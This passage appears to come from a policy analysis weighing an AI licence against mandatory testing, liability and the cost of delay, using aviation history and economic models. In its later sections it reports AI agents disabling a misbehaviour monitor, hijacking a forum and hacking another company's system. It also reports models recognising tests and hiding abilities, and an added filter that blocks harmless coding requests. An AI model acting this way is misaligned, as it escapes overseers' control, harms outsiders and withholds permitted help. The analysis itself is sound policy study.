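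- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Calling it a new function, they feared, might bring more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.
- In 2015 an employee with the same authority asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
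- In March 2017 the FAA issued an amended type certificate.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to regain control but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In a risk analysis that December, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

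On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX also crashed after a sensor fault, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

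At an illustrative $10 million per death, the deaths in the crashes amount to a loss of about $3.5 billion. The House committee counted eight US citizens among the dead on the Ethiopian flight. Their deaths would add only $80 million to the Circular's main tally, which leaves out harm to other countries.

By January 2020, Boeing expected the 737 MAX crisis to cost it over $18 billion. The risk of such losses gave it a strong financial reason to make the plane safe, but its managers still misjudged the danger. An AI developer might have a weaker incentive, because it could pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

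### What the inquiries found about delegation

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed excessive delegation, among other failures. It found four instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests, though not every instance broke a rule. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much.

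The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* was more restrained. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old designs and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's system did not give the delegated staff enough independence.

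Lack of expertise made these problems worse. Insurance Journal reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash. Even when the FAA had experts, its managers could overrule them, as the House committee says they did on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) found that European regulators also rely on manufacturers to help determine whether parts meet the standards, although they review some elements that the FAA does not. Ending delegation is therefore not the obvious remedy. An AI agency would do better to ask which findings it must always check itself.

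The MAX also weakens the argument that a licence (option D) is safer than mandatory testing with a blocking power (option C) because the applicant has to prove its case. Boeing had to show that the MAX met the rules, but it had no duty to hand over the alarming simulator result. Putting the burden of proof on the applicant helps much less if the applicant can choose the evidence. A duty to disclose bad test results might have done more than the certificate did, and either option could include one.

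An AI developer would have the same reason as Boeing to describe a major change as a minor one. If only "materially more capable" models need a new licence, someone other than the developer has to decide what counts as material.

### Reform and slower approvals

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf.

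The act set up an expert panel to review delegation at companies that build large aircraft. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had made retaliation against employees who do delegated work harder but still possible, for example through decisions about pay. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its own 14 recommendations as still open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing designs, under which the MAX won approval.

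The FAA certified the first version of the MAX about 13 months after its first flight, but approvals of later models have taken much longer. The smaller MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 and still had no certificate at the end of 2025. The act is only one possible cause. The grounding interrupted the work, and Boeing later had to redesign an engine de-icing system that could overheat. With so few new airliners to compare, nobody can say how many months the act added.

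Still, regulators tend to become more cautious with everything that follows a wrongful approval, or an accident that looks like one, as they did after thalidomide and Three Mile Island. An estimate of the cost of a wrongful approval should therefore include some extra delay for sound models that come later.

### The FAA's analysis of its own rules

The FAA has analysed a change to its certification rules in the way the Circular describes. Part 23 of its regulations covers aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats. In 2013 Congress told the agency to rewrite Part 23 to improve safety and cut costs. The new version specifies what a design must achieve instead of how to build it, and one rule on instrument displays replaced 32 earlier rules.

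The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains that standards meant for fast, complex aircraft had gradually spread to simple ones. A manufacturer with a new idea often needed an exemption or a finding that its design was equally safe, which could take the FAA 4 to 12 months. An advisory committee reported that manufacturers saw avoiding novelty as the only way to reduce the business risk of certification. It called the old rules a major barrier to adding safety equipment to existing aircraft and to building safer new ones.

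A rule meant to prevent accidents was keeping out equipment that would have prevented some of them. A licensing requirement for AI could have the same effect if developers had to wait months for permission to release a model with better safeguards.

The FAA estimated the effects over 20 years, in millions of 2015 dollars.

| | Undiscounted | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefits | 17.9 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
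| Savings on applications | 9.9 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Costs | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Net benefit | 23.9 | 14.4 | 7.1 |

Most of the costs are for training engineers, building a database and updating manuals. These costs all fall in the first year, so discounting does not reduce them. The safety benefits come mainly from new requirements that make aircraft harder to stall by accident. These benefits equal the value of about two lives, at the roughly $9.6 million per life the department then used.

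To estimate the savings, the FAA counted 37 applications a year for exemptions and similar approvals, averaging 15 to 21 pages depending on the type. It allowed eight hours per page for the applicant and for each of two FAA offices, and assumed that the new rules would halve the work. That gives the $9.9 million in the table. Elsewhere in the same document, the saving is $3.3 million, exactly a third as much, apparently because of an extra division by three. Even with the lower figure, the rule's benefits at a 7 percent discount rate are $7.7 million, about twice its costs.

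The larger omission is the safety equipment, which the FAA gave as a main reason for the rewrite but does not seem to have valued in dollars, presumably because nobody knew which devices manufacturers would have sold under easier rules. The analysis also compares new certification rules with old ones, not with having no certification. The FAA considered two alternatives, keeping the existing approval process and keeping the existing stall rules, and neither was stricter than the final rule. Because the rule was too small to count as economically significant, the FAA did not have to do the full analysis that a frontier AI licence would need.

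### How the forecast turned out

Some manufacturers had predicted that the new rules might make certification slower and more expensive, according to AVweb's *NTSB, Manufacturers Weigh In On Part 23 Changes*. At first they seemed to be right. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) reported that, almost three years after the rules took effect, the FAA had not finished reviewing any new aircraft designs under them, though 11 were in progress. Such reviews can take years anyway, but staff and manufacturers said approvals could now take longer than before.

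Broad goals left everyone unsure what counted as enough evidence. Manufacturers could follow detailed industry standards once the FAA had accepted them, but the agency accepted one set in 2018 and ruled on no others until September 2020. One applicant waited two years for the FAA to approve its method of showing that its design met the rules. Staff at one office said that an applicant had produced ten times as much documentation as the old rules would have required. Some reviewers checked the old rules to make sure they had missed nothing.

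There were also early signs of the hoped-for benefits. The FAA had approved electronic cockpit displays that are less likely to fail than the vacuum-driven instruments they replace. The pilots' association AOPA, in *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance*, cites an article crediting the rewrite with helping the manufacturer Garmin sell affordable safety equipment. One company developing a vertical-takeoff aircraft told GAO that it would have sought approval abroad first if the old rules had stayed.

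It is still unknown whether the rule's benefits have exceeded its costs. In 2020, GAO advised the FAA to measure the rule's effects on safety, cost and innovation. The FAA has since improved its guidance and started tracking how long it takes to accept industry standards. But as of November 2024, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and FAA officials said data on the cost to manufacturers would be difficult to obtain.

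This experience matters for AI because options D and E also set a broad goal, that a model must pose no significant risk of catastrophe. The first applicants would probably face long arguments about what evidence shows that a model meets it. Estimates of delay should therefore be higher for the first few years than for later ones.

### What made certification workable

Aircraft engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail, such as icing, engine failure and stalls, so the FAA can require a design to cope with each. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that some were still missed, since the danger came from a familiar sensor fault combined with new software and surprised pilots. The ways frontier AI can fail are only partly known. Developers can name the main dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, but they know much less about how a model might escape their control.

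According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the agency also works with applicants so that they know "exactly what standards they must meet". Many of those standards are numbers that anyone with the right equipment can check, such as the pressure a hydraulic system must withstand without bursting. AI testers can measure how well a model performs a hacking task, but they have not yet agreed on a score above which a model is too dangerous to release.

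AI is furthest behind aviation on accident data. Airliners carry flight recorders, and independent investigators publish what they find, so every manufacturer can learn from a competitor's crash. AI has no equivalent investigator. California requires developers to report serious incidents to a state agency, but the reports are confidential, and the agency will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

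The FAA can also correct a mistake by grounding an aircraft it has certified, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, but an AI agency could not withdraw a model once people had downloaded its weights.

A supporter of licensing could fairly answer that aviation did not start with these advantages. The Commerce Department began certifying aircraft in 1927, when engineers knew far less about why planes crashed, and the standards improved as investigators studied the wreckage. But each of those crashes killed a limited number of people. If the first serious AI accident could kill millions, an agency would have to learn mainly from tests and near misses, and no one else could learn from the near misses unless developers reported them.

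## Estimate the benefit of a veto before harm

The histories of drugs, reactors and aircraft give no figure for the share of dangerous products that a licence stops. There is also no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a yearly risk. An analyst therefore has to build the benefit of a licence from four assumptions:

yearly benefit = *p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

Here *p* is the yearly chance that a covered model causes a catastrophe if nobody has to review it, and *s* is the chance that a review catches the danger and stops the model. *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, and *r* is leakage, the share of blocked harm that happens anyway through foreign or open models, stolen weights or use inside the company.

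Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 percent, *s* is 0.5, *r* is 0.4 and *L* is $1 trillion. The licence is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $1 trillion, or $3 billion a year. At $10 million per death, a $1 trillion loss corresponds to 100,000 deaths, all of them American because the Circular's main tally leaves out deaths abroad.

The probability *p* and the loss *L* have to describe the same event. Anthropic's draft bill would count any loss above $1 billion as catastrophic, and such losses are presumably much more likely than losses of $1 trillion. An analyst who lowered *L* to $1 billion would therefore need to raise *p* as well. If *p* stayed at 1 percent, the estimated benefit would be only $3 million a year. An analyst can divide catastrophes into size bands, estimate each band separately and add the results.

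Because the formula multiplies its inputs, errors in them compound. With *p* at 0.1 percent, *s* at 0.2, *r* at 0.8 and *L* at $100 billion, the benefit is $4 million a year. With *p* at 2 percent, *s* at 0.7, *r* at 0.2 and *L* at $10 trillion, it is $112 billion. It would be hard to show that any of these eight values is unreasonable.

### What a licence adds to mandatory testing

The $3 billion is the benefit of a licence (option D) relative to no mandatory review. Under the Circular, the analyst also has to compare the licence with the next weaker option, mandatory testing with blocking power (option C). If option C stops 30 percent of dangerous models, it is worth $1.8 billion a year with the same *p*, *r* and *L*. The licence therefore adds $1.2 billion a year, which the analyst should compare with its extra cost over option C.

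Both options apply the same tests and the same standard of risk, so the difference must come from how the agency handles unclear results. Imagine 100 dangerous models. The tests clearly show the danger in 30, are ambiguous for another 30 and reveal nothing about the other 40. Under a blocking power, the government has to prove its case and stops only the first 30. Under a licence, the developer has to resolve the doubt, so the agency might also refuse 20 of the 30 ambiguous models because their developers cannot resolve it. That raises *s* from 0.3 to 0.5.

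Neither option stops the 40 models that pass every test. If better tests left only five ambiguous cases in 100, the licence could add at most 0.05 to *s*, worth $300 million a year. Better tests would therefore make both options more effective but shrink the advantage of a licence. Shifting the burden of proof would also lead the agency to hold up sound models with ambiguous results.

A licence has a second advantage if the agency is understaffed. If the agency failed to finish a third of its option C reviews within 30 days, the dangerous models in that third would reach the market, *s* would fall to 0.2, and the licence's extra benefit would rise to $1.8 billion.

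Both arguments have limits. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that putting the burden of proof on the applicant helps less when the applicant also chooses the evidence, and drug reviewers seem to make more mistakes when a deadline is close. A longer wait could also increase leakage by encouraging developers to keep using a model internally or customers to switch to a foreign one. If the wait raised *r* from 0.4 to 0.64 under the licence alone, the extra benefit would disappear.

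Preventing irreversible harm, often given as the main reason for a licence, is a good reason to act before release. Option C also allows action before release, so this reason favours a licence over option C only where the 30 days run out before the government can prove its case.

The prospect of review may also make developers more careful. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe this effect in *An FDA for AI?* as part of what they call approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with a veto. Companies test more because the regulator demands more evidence than they would demand themselves. They also want to stay on good terms with an agency that will judge their next product. If this care cut *p* from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the yearly benefit of the licence would rise from $3 billion to $3.7 billion, with $1 billion coming from the extra care and $2.7 billion from blocking dangerous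 models. Mandatory testing alone would probably have some of the same effect.

### Prior approval or liability afterwards

The government could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. According to *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), four things determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

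Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the first three mathematically. A company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, *a*(*x*). If an accident does harm *H*, society is best off when the company minimises

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *H*.

But a company cannot pay more than its assets, *y*, and victims sue it with only some probability, *q*. It therefore minimises

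*x* + *a*(*x*) × *q* × min(*H*, *y*),

where min(*H*, *y*) is the smaller of the two amounts. It acts as if the harm were smaller than it is.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion and has an even chance of being sued. If the catastrophe happened, the developer would expect to pay $50 billion, a twentieth of the harm. If each halving of the risk costs the same amount, about $700 million, the risk a developer accepts is inversely proportional to the loss it expects to bear. Society would do best to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent, but the developer stops at 2 percent.

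Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model, where the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do and so sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation still works better than liability if companies have few assets, if victims seldom sue, or if the companies pose similar risks. Combining the two is often best, though very weak liability adds nothing to regulation. When liability does help, the standard can be lower than under regulation alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

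Developers' limited ability to pay for the harm from an AI catastrophe is a reason to favour prior review. A developer's shares may be worth a great deal the day before a catastrophe, but much of that value would vanish once customers stopped trusting the company.

The chance of a suit supports the same conclusion, because victims of an engineered disease might never learn which model had helped its maker. Much smaller incidents have been slow to come to light. According to MacDonald (2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*), OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum when Reuters reported it. In October the company described two more incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

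Developers know their own models best, which mostly favours liability. But Shavell also considers cases where a regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. For AI, this could be classified intelligence about attackers. Regulation can then correct for companies that underestimate the danger. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after harm, while an agency has to review every model. Overall, these conditions support prior review for catastrophes and liability for smaller harms that victims can trace.

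Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add learning over time. In their model, a company first tests a product that may be good or bad for society. If the product reaches the market, people keep learning from its use, and the regulator can withdraw it. The company earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw.

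The best policy in this model depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If these outside benefits are small, companies spend too long testing poor prospects. The regulator should then use liability to discourage this and set the approval standard it would choose if it controlled the testing itself. If the outside benefits are large, companies give up on promising products too soon, so the regulator should drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than it would if it controlled the testing. Henry and colleagues think this fits existing practice. Aircraft makers face fairly lenient approval and a serious threat of liability, while drug companies face strict trials and rarely pay for harm.

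Frontier AI probably brings large benefits to people other than its developers, so the model seems to support a lenient licence without liability. But the model assumes that evidence of harm emerges gradually and that withdrawing the product stops the harm. Those assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers and gives poor tax advice, but they fail if the first clear sign of danger is an epidemic or if thousands of people already have the weights. Approval is then nearly irreversible, and the argument for leniency is much weaker.

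Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose harm becomes clear only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. An AI agency could seldom safely make that promise, because users keep finding new model abilities and new ways around safeguards after release.

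The model in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to the AI case because its developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A developer that thinks its AI model is harmless expects to pay little for harm, whatever the law says, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. Taxes on harm therefore fail to produce the right amount of testing. Under the best policy, the regulator either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the trial results to allow a wide release or withdraw the AI model. This resembles option D with a staged release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example.

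The agency's gain depends on what a small trial can reveal. In their model, the chance that a trial with *n* users produces useful information is (*n*/*k*)^α, where *k* is the number of users that guarantees it and α is below 1. If *n* is 1 percent of *k*, the chance is 63 percent when α is 0.1 but only 10 percent when α is 0.5. Trials among trusted customers would probably detect misuse poorly, since few of those customers are attackers. To find it, the agency would need red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a model do harm.

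### What tests detect and miss

Tests before release are best at measuring what a model can do. For example, testers can give it a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. In 2025, an AI agent placed in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Predicting what a model will do after release is harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing has become more difficult because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

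Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, such as chatting with users or writing code. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions about whether the record came from a test. They calculated the chance that the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real work. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

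At each of the three closed-source companies, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then may well do better. But these scores show only that models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or act on it.

Other research suggests that some do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with this awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave unusually well, but it might also misbehave because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Tests could therefore produce false alarms as well as false reassurance.

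An agency could not use a single measure of evaluation awareness to decide how far to discount a test result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that different ways of thinking about a test affect a model's behaviour differently, and recommends that testers report these ways of thinking separately instead of just trying to suppress all mention of testing.

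*s* probably differs between dangers. A dangerous model would have to underperform deliberately to pass a test of hacking ability, but it would only have to behave well for a while to pass a test of whether it obeys its operators. Suppose that reviews catch 60 percent of models that could help attackers and 20 percent of those that could escape control. The overall *s* is then 0.5 if three-quarters of the risk comes from attackers, and 0.4 if half does.

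Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI testing can yet support a system like drug approval. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, but AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Red-teamers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008 had a similar weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

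They also question what an agency would be approving, since users can alter a model after its review. Even the FDA struggles to get tests done once a product is on sale. Of 85 follow-up studies that drug companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008, only 26 were complete five years later.

Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these obstacles as permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and early federal law let the government remove drugs from the market but not veto them beforehand. An agency could similarly learn which tests work while enforcing lighter AI rules, which is an argument for starting with option B or C. But Carpenter and Ezell add that a catastrophe during this learning period might be hard to recover from, so the most severe risks may need stricter rules from the start.

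### How blocked harm happens anyway

For example, leakage of 40 percent could consist of 20 points from foreign and open models, 15 from use inside the company and 5 from stolen weights. A deployment licence does not reduce the last two. If a training licence with security rules (option E) eliminated both, the yearly benefit would rise from $3 billion to $4 billion.

Recent incidents show that the risk from internal use is real, but not how large it is. OpenAI's agents disabled an internal system that monitored them for misbehaviour (Rao 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). The company had disclosed six other incidents in September (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Agents can also harm outsiders. In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent acting on its own hacked a system at Hugging Face, a company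 that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson 2026). A deployment licence would cover such an agent only if its developer had applied to release the underlying model.

Foreign and open models may cause more leakage than internal use and theft together. Suppose people would use a dangerous model for 24 months, with its expected harm spread evenly over that time. The agency blocks it, but after some months a developer beyond the agency's reach releases an equally dangerous one. The table shows the resulting leakage, ignoring other routes, and the yearly benefit if *p* is 1 percent and *L* is $1 trillion.

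| Gap before an equivalent model appears | Leakage | Benefit of the licence | Extra benefit over option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 87.5% | $0.6 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 6 months | 75% | $1.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 12 months | 50% | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 24 months | 0% | $5 billion | $2 billion |

Keeping this kind of leakage to 20 percent would require a gap of about 19 months. If foreign or open models follow within a few months, the $3 billion estimate is much too high. The gap may differ between hacking and biology, so the analyst should estimate it separately for each.

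Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that leakage will eventually make any licence ineffective. Malicious developers can ignore the rule, and catching them gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. They estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Policing such cheap training would require extreme surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They conclude that a licence would provide "a few years of time" at most.

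They add that a licence could raise *p* or *L* instead of lowering them. If it left only a few companies able to build the best models, thousands of products would depend on the same model and share its security flaws.

One reply is that a frontier licence does not need to catch every developer. The largest developers are well-known companies that would probably obey, and Carpenter and Ezell note that very large training runs may be visible to the companies that supply the computing power. But such a licence helps only while dangerous abilities require large runs. A well-funded foreign developer also need not wait for costs to fall, so the protection may not last even the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

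Another reply is that delay is valuable because software companies can fix flaws and governments can stockpile vaccines while a dangerous model is off the market. Even if nobody used the time, postponing a $1 trillion loss by a year would save about $29 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. With *p* at 1 percent and *s* at 0.5, the expected saving is about $150 million a year, a small part of the original $3 billion. That benefit remains even if every blocked catastrophe happens a year later.

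Strict rules at home might also drive development abroad. Carpenter and Ezell take this risk seriously but point out that European countries once had weaker drug rules than the United States and later moved towards the American approach. That shift took decades, and there might be less time for AI licensing to spread.

The evasion argument is strongest as a claim that *r* is close to 1. At 90 percent leakage, the licence would still provide $500 million a year in benefits, but only $200 million more than option C. Whether that is enough to justify the licence depends on what it costs.

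### Working backwards from the cost

Nobody can estimate *p* or *L* with much confidence. In such cases, the Circular lets an agency use break-even analysis. For the step from option C to option D, the break-even yearly chance of a catastrophe is

*p* = extra cost ÷ (extra *s* × (1 − *r*) × *L*).

The table uses the earlier illustrative values, an extra *s* of 0.2 and an *r* of 0.4. The costs are also illustrative.

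| Loss from a catastrophe | Extra cost of $0.5 billion a year | Extra cost of $2 billion a year | Extra cost of $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 4.2% | 17% | 83% |
| $1 trillion | 0.42% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| $10 trillion | 0.042% | 0.17% | 0.83% |

If the licence costs an extra $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the licence pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at least 1.7 percent, or about one every 60 years. This makes the disagreement more precise, because on these figures someone who puts the yearly chance at one in 1,000 should reject the licence, while someone who puts it at one in 20 should support it.

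But the calculation shows only what a supporter must believe, not whether the belief is true, and an agency could present a low break-even figure as if it were evidence of the risk. A reader may also overlook how much the figure depends on the other assumptions. If the licence raised *s* by only 0.05, the break-even chance would be 6.7 percent instead of 1.7 percent. The analyst should therefore calculate break-even values for the extra *s* and for leakage as well. With *p* at 1 percent and *L* at $1 trillion, the licence would have to stop 33 more dangerous models in every 100 than option C does to justify an extra cost of $2 billion.

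An analyst could justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough loss. If *L* is $100 trillion, the licence breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 6,000, and no test or historical record could show whether the real chance is above or below that. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the most restrictive policy just because someone can imagine the end of the world, and say that a worst-case analysis should also consider how people would respond to the worst case.

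For a rule with effects above $1 billion a year, a break-even figure would not be enough, because OIRA also requires a formal quantitative treatment of uncertainty. The agency would have to publish a range for *p* and explain its source. Experts could supply the range, but they would probably disagree widely, so the agency should show how the result changes with each expert's estimate instead of reporting only the average.

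## Estimate the cost of delay

A licence has a cost even if the agency approves every model, because people have to wait for better AI. For each release, the analyst can estimate this cost as

cost of delay = *V* × *D* ÷ 365.

*V* is the yearly surplus that the new model adds over the one it replaces. Surplus is the value users get beyond what they pay, plus what sellers earn beyond their costs. *D* is the binding delay, the number of days a review delays the model past the date the developer would otherwise have released it.

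Suppose *V* is $10 billion and *D* is 60 days, the difference between the 90-day wait in option D and the 30-day wait in option C. Each release then costs $10 billion × 60 ÷ 365, or about $1.64 billion, and ten releases a year cost $16.4 billion. At that cost, under the assumptions of the earlier break-even table, a licence would break even only if the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe were almost 14 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a new model really adds $10 billion a year.

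### How much a new model adds

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one random offer between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50, which implies a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year for 115 million users. By July the figure was $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

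Most of this total comes from a minority of enthusiasts. The median user would have accepted about $11 a month, and if everyone had accepted that amount, the surplus would have been only $16 billion a year. But 12 percent refused even $500, so the true average may be higher. People may also answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one.

The survey estimates that losing all AI tools for 60 days would cost users about $28 billion. But a licence would leave the existing models in place, so the analyst needs only the value of new models' improvement over them.

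The growth in consumer surplus puts a rough ceiling on the value of new models to consumers. The surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, whereas ten releases worth $10 billion each would have added $100 billion. Some of the $67 billion came from people who started using AI for reasons unrelated to new models. Of the $56 billion increase up to March 2026, about $31 billion came from existing users valuing AI more. The value per user fell slightly from March to July. Stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the public in June and July, perhaps too late to affect the survey answers.

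The survey leaves out the gains to businesses, but forecasts for the whole economy partly capture them. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is roughly $45 billion of extra output for each year of progress. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a productivity gain of less than 0.66 percent over ten years, or under $20 billion a year.

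If every release arrives 60 days late, the AI available on any given day is what would have been available 60 days earlier without the delay. The yearly cost is then the yearly growth in AI's value multiplied by 60/365, regardless of how many releases produce that growth. The table shows the result for each estimate, in billions of dollars a year.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly growth in value | 30-day delay | 60-day delay | 90-day delay |
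|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | 20 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 45 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Stanford consumer surveys | 67 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| Illustrative case | 100 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 24.7 |

The rows measure different things that partly overlap, so the analyst should not add them. They all count all the growth as coming from new models, although some of it comes from people learning to use older ones. But both forecasts date from 2025 and may be far too low because models have improved so much since then.

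Counting releases gives less stable results. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that a frontier model holds the top place for 41 days on average, which means about nine changes a year. Tunguz also finds a median gap of about three and a half months between large improvements. If each release is worth $10 billion a year and is delayed by 60 days, the delay costs about $14.6 billion for nine releases a year, but about $5.6 billion for three or four large improvements. An analyst who counts only the large improvements should also give each one a higher value.

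### What to count and what to leave out

Developers' revenue is a poor substitute for surplus because it misses most of the value to users and includes money that only pays for chips and electricity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their surplus estimate of $172 billion with about $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue. For 2024, two of the same researchers estimated a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

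A developer's loss is not always a loss to the country. If a delay sends customers to an American rival, the rival's extra profit offsets the developer's lost profit, and the remaining cost is whatever the customers lose by using a worse model. If the rival is foreign, the Circular's main analysis excludes its gain, so the lost American profit counts in full.

A delay can also postpone a price cut. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), down from $10 for the previous version. A 60-day licensing delay would have kept customers paying the old price for longer. Most of the extra payment would have been a transfer to Anthropic. Postponing the price cut would have been a real cost only to the extent that the new model was cheaper to run or the old price discouraged use.

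The analyst also has to subtract any review time that overlaps with tests the developer would run anyway. Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If such tests take 30 days and a 90-day review starts at the same time, the review adds 60 days of delay. If the agency accepts applications only after the tests are complete, the review adds all 90.

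Two government interventions in 2026 caused shorter delays than that. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview in late June at the government's request and released it to the public about two weeks later, on 9 July. At $10 billion a year, these delays would have cost about $520 million and $380 million. The GPT-5.6 delay was formally voluntary. A White House official insisted that companies need no permission to release a model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

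Forrester's *Total Recall* concluded that the suspension of Fable 5 probably did businesses little immediate harm, because most had not yet built anything important on it. But those businesses also started building 19 days later, and if the next model arrives on schedule, they lose 19 days of Fable 5 when it is most useful to them.

A review can also leave a model less useful for as long as people use it. Before the government lifted its controls, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If it cost users 5 percent of a $10 billion yearly gain, they would lose $500 million a year, about as much as they lost from the 19 days offline. The delay formula omits this cost, so the analyst should estimate it separately.

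### One late model or slower progress

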